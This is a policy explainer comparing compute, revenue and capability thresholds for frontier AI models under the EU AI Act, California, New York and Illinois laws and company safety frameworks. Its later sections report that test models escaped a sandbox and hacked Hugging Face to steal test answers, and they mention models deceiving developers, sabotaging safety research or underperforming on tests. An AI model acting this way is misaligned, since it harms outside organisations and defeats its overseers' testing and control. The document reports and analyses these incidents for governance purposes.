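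Developers in the lower tier must keep technical documentation for regulators, give other companies the information they need to build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the documentation duties and the need for a representative, unless the model has systemic risk.

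A model enters the stricter tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the European Commission's *Recital 111* defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model's specifications don't show whether it meets this definition, so the law adds a presumption based on training compute. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise.

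The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can use the notice to argue that the model is less capable than the figure suggests. The extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold. If the Commission accepts the argument, they end when it tells the developer. The model therefore stays in the stricter tier during the dispute, whereas most export controls leave a new item uncontrolled until governments agree to list it.

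artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four fairly general extra duties: testing the model, including with deliberate attacks; assessing and reducing systemic risks; reporting serious incidents; and protecting the model and its hardware from theft and attack. The Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking the rules since 2 August 2026, although developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

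The European Commission can also place a single model in the stricter tier by decision, whatever its compute. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it. The Commission also says, in its answers about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

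The presumption is in some tension with the definition behind it, because the 10²⁵ threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it, while the most advanced models keep improving. A model that was among the best when the Act was written may now be far behind, and its developer could reasonably argue that it no longer has high-impact capabilities, even if it is just as dangerous as before.

### Three state laws with the same two tests

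California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have passed into law but take effect on 1 January 2027. All three use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which first appeared in a 2023 order by President Biden that required developers to report large training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that a business that only uses other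 companies' models, or builds products on them, is in neither group.

Every frontier developer has to publish a short report with each new model, covering basic facts such as its release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. The developer must also report critical safety incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. All three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. The model must have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

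Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they define capability thresholds, test for them and respond when a model reaches one. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Lower tier | Stricter tier | What the stricter tier adds |
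|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Over 10²³ FLOP and generates language, or images or video from text (indicative) | Over 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption), or a Commission decision | Model testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | In force | Over 10²⁶ operations | Also over $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments |
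| New York RAISE Act | Law, effective January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus registration and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, effective January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit; framework and audits start in 2028 |

The laws differ more in how they check compliance than in whom they cover. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, but New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. If lives are in imminent danger, all three require the developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours.

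Only Illinois requires an outside audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and must report whether the developer has substantially complied. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days. The auditor checks whether the company has done what the law and its own framework require, so a company with lenient thresholds could still pass.

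New York added a revenue test to its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, when it adopted California's tests. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also had a separate test for smaller models trained with the help of a larger one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the March amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

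The revenue test also affects who can be fined. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a clause on civil penalties for missing documents, false statements and unreported incidents, but it refers only to large frontier developers. A smaller company with an equally powerful model must also report incidents, but that clause sets no fine if it doesn't.

Federal policy could still weaken the state laws. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets.

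### Proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed a law of this kind. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026): the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

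The proposals differ mainly in what they would require of developers. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as drug companies must before selling a new medicine. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties without being instructed to.

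The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go further and outlaw a whole tier. It would ban superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits. The list defines systems by function, so it could cover a system regardless of its training compute. The magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Security researchers made a similar complaint about the Wassenaar entry on intrusion software.

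### Capability thresholds in company policies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy based on capability thresholds in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. It also describes these frameworks as a foundation for the state laws and the EU AI Act. Companies had therefore written capability tiers before lawmakers began to require them.

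The thresholds describe what a model could help someone do. A model reaches Anthropic's first weapons threshold, for example, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. In March 2025 Anthropic added a higher threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. It also split its AI research threshold in two, with one for models that can do the work of a junior researcher and another for models that can dramatically speed up AI progress.

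Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff first checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one they had fully tested. One sign was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods. If the model was notably more capable, they ran a full assessment. The company could keep the basic safeguards, called ASL-2, only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise it had to apply the stricter ASL-3 safeguards and test again to make sure the model did not need even stricter ones.

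OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical, for a model's capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Automated tests come first, and experts may follow with slower studies. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then recommends safeguards. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release it.

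The same rating can require different safeguards in different fields. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that a High rating for biology requires both security against theft and protection against misuse by customers, while a High rating for self-improvement requires only security. That makes some sense, since the main danger from a model that speeds up AI research may be that someone steals it. The commentary also notes that the 2025 policy had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical models.

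Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its September 2025 framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The company sets an "alert threshold" below each level to give warning before a model reaches it. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google judged that it had not reached the level itself. When a model reaches a level, the company reviews a written argument that the risks are acceptable before releasing it. For some AI research levels, it also does this before using the model widely inside the company.

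Under these policies, the company that built a model decides its tier. Outside experts and government institutes test some models before release, but no authority has to confirm the company's decision. Under the older control lists, a manufacturer may classify its own product, but governments write the list entries and can overrule the classification.

State law has made the policies somewhat more binding. New York, for instance, can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal purposes, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new document uses the term "systemic" risk for both catastrophic risk under California law and systemic risk under EU law.

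Anthropic has instead loosened the link between thresholds and safeguards. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in February 2026 puts advice for the whole industry and the company's own plans in separate chapters. It relies more on published risk reports, some of them reviewed by outsiders, and moves its notes on the ASL tiers to an appendix. On balance, GovAI preferred a company that admits its limits to one that stands by promises it will not fulfil. But it left open whether the new version would do more good than harm, which would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how other companies reacted. One drawback is that outsiders will find it harder to judge whether a company's overall argument about risk is sound than to check whether it applied the safeguards a tier required.

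### Claude Opus 4 and the stricter tier

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had used them. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold, which it had been able to do for every earlier model. It had not established that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

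The test results made the decision difficult. In one trial, volunteers wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts graded them. Volunteers who could use Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Their plans were clearly better but still had serious gaps, and even someone with a good plan would have much left to do to produce a working weapon. An experiment to settle whether the model helps people do that would be unethical.

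Anthropic's policy covered this kind of doubt by reserving the basic tier for models clearly far from the threshold. The company added filters that check conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of weapons-related answers. It also applied more than 100 security measures to make the model harder to steal, including limits on how quickly data could leave its systems. It called the step "precautionary and provisional" and said it might relax the safeguards if further testing showed the model did not need them.

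Omitting necessary safeguards would do more harm than adding unnecessary ones. With unnecessary safeguards, Anthropic would spend money on security and the model would refuse reasonable questions from some biologists. But without the safeguards, if they were needed, the model might help someone kill many people. The US government uses similar reasoning when it puts an unlisted item under temporary control.

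The case is weaker evidence about how a company would act under more pressure. Anthropic was still able to release the model on the day it announced the safeguards. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Even so, it accepted stricter duties that no law required at the time and most of its competitors did not yet have.

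OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definite evidence that the model had reached that level. It faced a more serious case a year later, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. Because the Critical level applies during development, OpenAI couldn't address the doubt just by adding safeguards at launch.

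### How AI tiers compare with older control lists

AI rules describe models by name, measured property, function or purpose. Older control lists use the first three, and catch-all controls add purpose.

| Method | Where AI rules use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The Commission designates one model as having systemic risk | Covers only that model, and only after the Commission has noticed it |
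| Measured property of the model | 10²³, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations | Training compute only roughly tracks what a model can do |
| Measured property of the developer or market | $500 million in revenue; 10,000 business users | Reflects size or reach more than danger |
| Function | "High-impact capabilities"; company thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research | Needs difficult tests, and experts may disagree about the results |
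| Purpose | Exemptions, such as New York's for academic research at accredited colleges | The same model can be dangerous whatever its developer intended |

Purpose matters much less in AI tiers than in the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), where it decides whether a toxic chemical is a weapon. AI laws mostly use it to exclude models. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model, for example, excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. A chemical usually has one holder, whose plans inspectors can ask about, but millions of people with different purposes may use the same AI model.

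### Choosing between compute, capability and the developer

California's law directs officials who review its definitions to consider how early a developer can tell whether the law applies, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can check the answer. Training compute does well on the first two criteria. A developer chooses how many chips to use and for how long, so it knows before training starts roughly how much compute a model will take. Outsiders can make a rough estimate if they know how large the model and its training data are, but many companies no longer publish these figures.

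Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that a compute threshold applies even when nobody has foreseen the danger. Evaluators test for the dangers they have thought of, but a new kind of model may fail in a way nobody expected. Al Ramiah and colleagues want governments to be able to halt the largest training runs, so it matters to them that a limit applies before a dangerous model exists. Their argument also supports milder rules, because a regulator can ask for safety plans while there is still time to change the model.

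The main objection is that training compute is a weak proxy for danger. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons: a model can do better if it spends more computing time on each answer, software that gives it tools and memory can make it much more capable, and developers can fit abilities that once needed a data centre into models that run on ordinary computers. Ansari suggests, as an illustration and not a measured result, that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might match one trained with 10²⁶ by working longer on each problem. None of the thresholds in these laws counts the computing a customer uses to run a finished model.

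DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the formula above. That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, yet V3 performed nearly as well as the best American models of early 2025. The calculation leaves out some later training, and performing well on general tests doesn't make a model dangerous. But V3 shows how far better methods can reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose that experts lower the threshold whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute.

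A capability test measures something much closer to the danger than training compute does. It would treat two equally capable models alike, even if one took ten times as much compute to train. But the developer gets the result only after training, and it depends on how hard the testers try to bring out the model's abilities. Outsiders also can't easily check it without access to the model. Capability tests are therefore a poor way to decide who must start following the rules, but a good way to decide which safeguards a particular model needs.

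Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that regulators should focus on companies that spend very large amounts on AI research, instead of on individual models. Many risks depend on how a company behaves, such as how well it protects its models from theft and how it uses models it never releases. A company that must follow safety rules across all its work also has less reason to keep one model just below a limit. Company spending changes more slowly than the technology, so a test based on spending may need revising less often.

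The states' revenue test gives only part of this benefit. Company accounts are easy to check, and the test spares start-ups the cost of a full safety framework. But a laboratory funded by investors can train a very powerful model while earning almost no revenue, and it would stay in the lower tier. New York's original test, based on spending on computing, would have covered it. A test based on the developer can also miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. California's legislators acknowledged this when they wrote that such models might need another law in future.

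*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises lawmakers to choose them to suit each rule's purpose. The state laws roughly do this. They use compute to find the developers that might build a dangerous model, revenue to decide which can afford the heavier duties, and capability tests to decide what safeguards each model needs. Ansari likewise accepts compute as a first filter but not as a complete system. But a model that the compute filter misses may never undergo capability tests unless its developer runs them voluntarily.

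## How a model can fall outside an AI tier, and the rules against avoidance

A model can stay below a threshold for different reasons. Its developer may have found a method that needs less computing power, without thinking about the law. The law may leave some choice about what to count or how to describe the model, and the developer may have picked the reading with fewer duties. Or the developer may have deliberately designed the model to stay below the threshold and avoid those duties.

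There is plenty of public evidence of honest technical change. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a third of the EU's compute threshold, and its shortage of chips was an obvious reason to use less compute. Developers also openly use large models to help train small ones, which are cheaper to run. There is less evidence about counting and description, mainly official rules that leave room for judgement and a few public disputes, such as one in February 2026 over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

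There is no well-documented public case of a developer keeping a model under a compute threshold to avoid the law. Anyone could compare the known specifications of Nvidia's chips for China with the US limits, but many AI developers keep their training compute secret. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that governments rely on the figures developers report and have no independent technical way to check them. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody does it.

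Bommasani and colleagues warn of a related problem when companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them. They point to an earlier New York AI policy that worked this way and led to widespread "null compliance". If a company publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is exempt or ignoring the law.

The largest developers may have little reason to keep a model below a regulatory threshold. New York's original definition of a frontier model required more than $100 million in computing costs, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Publishing a report and a safety framework costs little by comparison. A smaller developer near the EU's lower threshold probably has more reason to stay below it.

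### What the EU counts as training compute

Whether a model crosses a compute threshold depends on which computation is counted. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a general rule that developers should count all computation that contributed to a model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

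| Developers should count | Developers need not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and any later training | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Running a model to write private training data | Running a model to write training data that is publicly accessible |
| The training behind any existing model whose weights (its adjustable values) go into the new one | The training of a larger model whose outputs the new one learns from |
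| | The training of auxiliary models, such as those that grade answers |
| | Experiments that only teach the staff something |

If a developer has a model write 100 training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. Every operation counts equally, whatever the precision of the numbers, so a developer cannot lower its total by switching to lower precision.

Because experiments are excluded, a company can experiment extensively to find an efficient method and still report a low total for the final model. That is reasonable if the total is meant to describe the model, but the total is then a poor guide to how much work went into developing it.

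Developers must estimate the total before the main training run and track it for the rest of the model's life. The estimate may be off by up to 30 per cent, so a developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith may already have crossed the 10²⁵ threshold. Developers must also record their method and assumptions, which officials can then check.

The Commission also treats everything a developer does to a model after the main training run as work on the same model, so releasing an improved version under a new name does not restart the count. California and New York have a similar rule. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications toward the total. Cooley notes that this wording comes almost verbatim from California's SB 53, and that later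 training can push a model over the threshold even if the original run did not.

### Training on another model's outputs

In distillation, a developer uses a large model, or text it has produced, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A compute threshold then covers only part of the computation behind the smaller model's abilities. Under the EU guidelines, the developer counts the compute used to generate private training data but not the much larger amount used to train the model that generated it.

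There are practical reasons for this. A company that uses another company's model to train its own may have no way to find out how much compute went into that model. The Commission excludes public data written by models because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. Counting the larger model's compute in full would also put many weak models in the strict tier just because a strong model helped train them.

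The guidelines are less clear when one company makes both models. They list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and therefore use a broad interpretation of "model". Under that interpretation, a small version of a company's own model might belong to the same tier as the original, though the separate counting rule suggests that it might not.

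Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that the version of the law signed in December 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The March 2026 amendment removed that clause, so a distilled model counts as a frontier model only if its own training used more than 10²⁶ operations.

### Modifying someone else's model

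Many companies adapt an existing model instead of training their own. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the threshold for the model's tier.

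A Commission spokesperson said companies making a small modification "should not be unduly burdened", according to The Stack, a technology news site. The limit is relative because the same amount of extra training data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed limit would have been stricter for companies that adapt large models.

The European Commission acknowledged that few modifications currently meet the one-third test and called the test "primarily forward-looking". If a modification of a systemic-risk model meets it, the new version is presumed to belong in the strict tier too, and the company that made the modification must notify the Commission.

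The test's main weakness is that it measures the size of a modification, not its effect. Ansari notes that fine-tuning can remove a model's built-in safeguards, which could make the model much more dangerous without making it more capable. The Commission has some room to respond because the one-third figure is only indicative. The underlying question is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

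The original developer cannot use the one-third rule by hiring another company to do the later training, because work done on its behalf counts as its own. Control of the model's weights is an important factor in deciding who made the modification.

Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the New York law covers them. The law's text seems to exclude most of them, because it defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, the required computing power to train the model. A company that adds a little training to another firm's model has not used that much computing power.

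### Computing power spent when customers use a model

Compute thresholds do not count the extra computing a model can use on each problem after release. The EU guidelines count the computing used to run a model only when its outputs become private training data. Ansari also reviewed the 2023 US order, since revoked, and Britain's non-statutory approach to frontier AI, and found that neither tied any duty to the computing used to run a model.

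It would be hard to include this computing in a threshold that applies before release, because the developer does not yet know how long customers will run the model or which tools they will give it. Two customers could also use the same model so differently that it would belong in a different tier for each.

Capability tests can partly fill this gap if testers give the model as much time and as many tools as a determined customer would. The law can also let officials consider more than the training figure.

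### The Commission's power to designate a model

The EU has such a provision. The Commission can place a model in the strict tier regardless of its training compute, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a panel of scientific experts. This power could cover a model that gets its abilities from distillation, efficient training or heavy use of computing after release.

The extra duties begin when the Commission informs the developer of its decision. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new and detailed reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

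The Commission can also designate a model whose developer should have notified it but didn't. The duties then apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so the developer can't lawfully delay them by staying silent, and it may also be fined.

However, developers do not have to notify the Commission about models below the threshold, so it may know little about the models for which it most needs this power.

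### Corporate structure

A revenue test would be easy to avoid if a company could move its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales. SB 53 and the New York law prevent this by counting the revenue of all a developer's affiliates along with its own. New York defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, whether directly or through other companies.

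Under the rule, a large minority investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the laboratory. New York's definition of a person also includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which might let the state treat companies that train a model together as one developer.

The EU's compute tiers have no revenue test, so corporate structure matters mainly for deciding who has the duties. If a company pays another firm to develop a model and then sells that model under its own name, the company that commissioned it is the responsible provider. In a consortium, the responsible provider is usually the coordinator. If a developer outside the EU clearly forbids use of its model in the EU, but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the second company becomes responsible.

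### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Disputes about company capability tiers concern wording more than arithmetic. In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said this was a precaution, as it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

The framework also calls for safeguards against the model, in case it deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards and had therefore broken the law, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

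OpenAI disputed both claims (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said the framework required these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

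Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, replied that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any doubtful wording before the release. It also questioned the finding on autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. A model may also underperform on tests, so a low score does not rule out an ability as reliably as a laboratory assay rules out a chemical in a sample.

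OpenAI's reading may be what its staff always intended, but the company wrote the framework and could have amended it before the release. OpenAI also treated two similar doubts differently. It assumed that the model had High cyber capabilities when it could not tell, but concluded that the model lacked autonomy when it could not measure autonomy directly. The California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

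### Whether the Hugging Face attack showed Critical capabilities

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of a test environment. The models then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Several safety advocates thought this met OpenAI's definition of Critical, the tier at which it had promised to halt development until it specified suitable safeguards.

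The wording was again open to dispute. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, one way to reach the Critical tier is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading put OpenAI's models in that tier, but acknowledged that the flaws the models had used might not be severe enough. OpenAI did not answer questions about the tier and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. About two weeks later, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in another model, Astra.

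The models reportedly worked on their own for days, which would seem to meet the autonomy condition OpenAI had relied on in February. But neither was GPT-5.3-Codex, so the attack does not show that OpenAI misjudged the earlier model.

### Internal use under the state laws

The attack also exposed a gap in incident reporting. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack to the state. Developers must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk results in harm. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

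That exclusion may be narrower than it sounds. In New York's version, a developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The exclusion covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether the models would escape, so a regulator could argue that the exclusion did not apply. The regulator would still have to show deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk.

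State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that the law was still strong but that legislators had more to do. In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against the law the year before, said it should go further. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

The state laws partly cover internal use, because large developers must regularly send officials confidential summaries of their assessments of its risks. But a developer has to publish a report on a model only when it deploys the model, and New York's definition of deployment excludes giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate it. The public may therefore know nothing about a powerful model that a company uses only internally.

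### Whether the EU's research exemption covers testing

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the European Commission was investigating the Hugging Face attack and an incident in which an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Both happened during testing, and the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied.

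Some doubt that the Act covers unreleased models because of the type of law it is. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, called the Act "product legislation" in an interview with Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. It is built around concepts such as placing a product on the market, so Gori thought applying it to unreleased models raised "complex interpretive questions". There is also a practical case for an exemption, because developers need to run dangerous tests before release and might test less thoroughly if every bad result created legal trouble.

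The Commission says a developer must assess and reduce a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agreed that the Commission had the necessary powers but said it needed more staff and political support to use them. The Commission has said that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required about an incident in May, when its models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a software library service. Officials therefore already seem to think the Act covers at least some accidents during tests.

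The Commission's case is stronger for a model already on the market. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as the same model from its main training run onward, so a company's duties for a model it sells also cover continued testing of that model. OpenAI had recently released GPT-5.6 Sol when it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but it had not released the other model.

The European Commission's guidelines treat some internal use of an unreleased model as placing it on the market, such as when a company relies on the model for processes essential to a service it sells. That might cover a model that helps run a company's products, but it is hard to apply to one that is only being tested. The power to designate individual models would not help either, because it applies only to models that meet the AI Act's definition.

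The CWC's general purpose criterion permits a chemical for research only if its type and quantity fit that purpose. The AI Act's research exclusion has no similar limit on a model's size or abilities, so on a literal reading it could cover a company's most powerful model.

By early December 2026, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials had requested information and were assessing the replies. If the Commission imposes a fine, the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide how far the exemption extends, since only that court can interpret the Act authoritatively.

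## Who can change AI tiers, and how quickly

An AI company can change its own capability tiers in a day, but changing a tier in law takes longer. The European Commission needs at least a few months to move the EU's compute threshold, and American state legislatures have to pass another bill. Models keep improving in the meantime, so a tier can go out of date before anyone has agreed how to fix it.

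### The European Commission's power to move the threshold

The EU AI Act lets the Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold by a delegated act, a regulation that updates limited parts of a law without reopening the rest. The Commission can use the same method to add benchmarks and other signs of high-impact capabilities, and to revise the criteria for designating a single model. The procedure has four steps:

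1. The Commission consults experts from each member state and normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment.
2. It adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.
3. Either body can object within three months, or give itself three more months to decide.
4. If neither objects, the act takes effect.

Silence counts as consent, as it does in the short route for amending the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want regulators to be able to revise thresholds quickly, cite this procedure as an example.

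There is no sign that the Commission has used it to change the threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update because the threshold dates from 2023, but that the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi saw a conflict between keeping the law current and keeping it predictable. A developer may plan a training run many months ahead and needs to know which duties will apply when the run ends.

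People can also disagree about whether the threshold should rise or fall. A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models has to rise as those models use more computing power, while one meant to catch a fixed level of danger has to fall as training methods improve. The Act allows either change. The Commission can more easily change the lower tier's 10²³ figure because it appears only in the Commission's guidelines, which it can rewrite without asking the Parliament or the Council.

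EU lawmakers amended other parts of the Act in 2026 through the ordinary legislative procedure. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* dates the Commission's proposal to November 2025, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) says the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Eight months is fast for EU legislation, since the original law took from 2021 to 2024, according to *AI Act*, a timeline from the European Parliament's research service.

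The lawmakers had to act before 2 August, when duties for many "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, would otherwise have begun. The amendment mainly postponed these duties. The Commission has no such deadline for deciding on the compute threshold.

### Yearly advice in California, new bills in every state

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to recommend any changes to the legislature. The department cannot make the changes itself. An ordinary Californian law takes effect on 1 January of the year after it passes, so a change recommended at the start of 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028 at the earliest. Legislators can act faster with an urgency bill, but that needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

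An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have made the compute figure quicker to update by letting a state agency set it itself from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

New York and Illinois also wrote their tests into statute, so changing the figures takes another act. New York has already done this once, replacing the RAISE Act's test of computing costs with a revenue test about three months after the governor signed the law, under a deal the governor and legislators had made at the signing. Bommasani and colleagues had advised lawmakers to be ready to replace a metric as well as update its value, and New York's amendment shows that a legislature can replace one quickly. However, the amendment also removed the clause on distilled models and cut the penalties, so most of these quick changes favoured developers.

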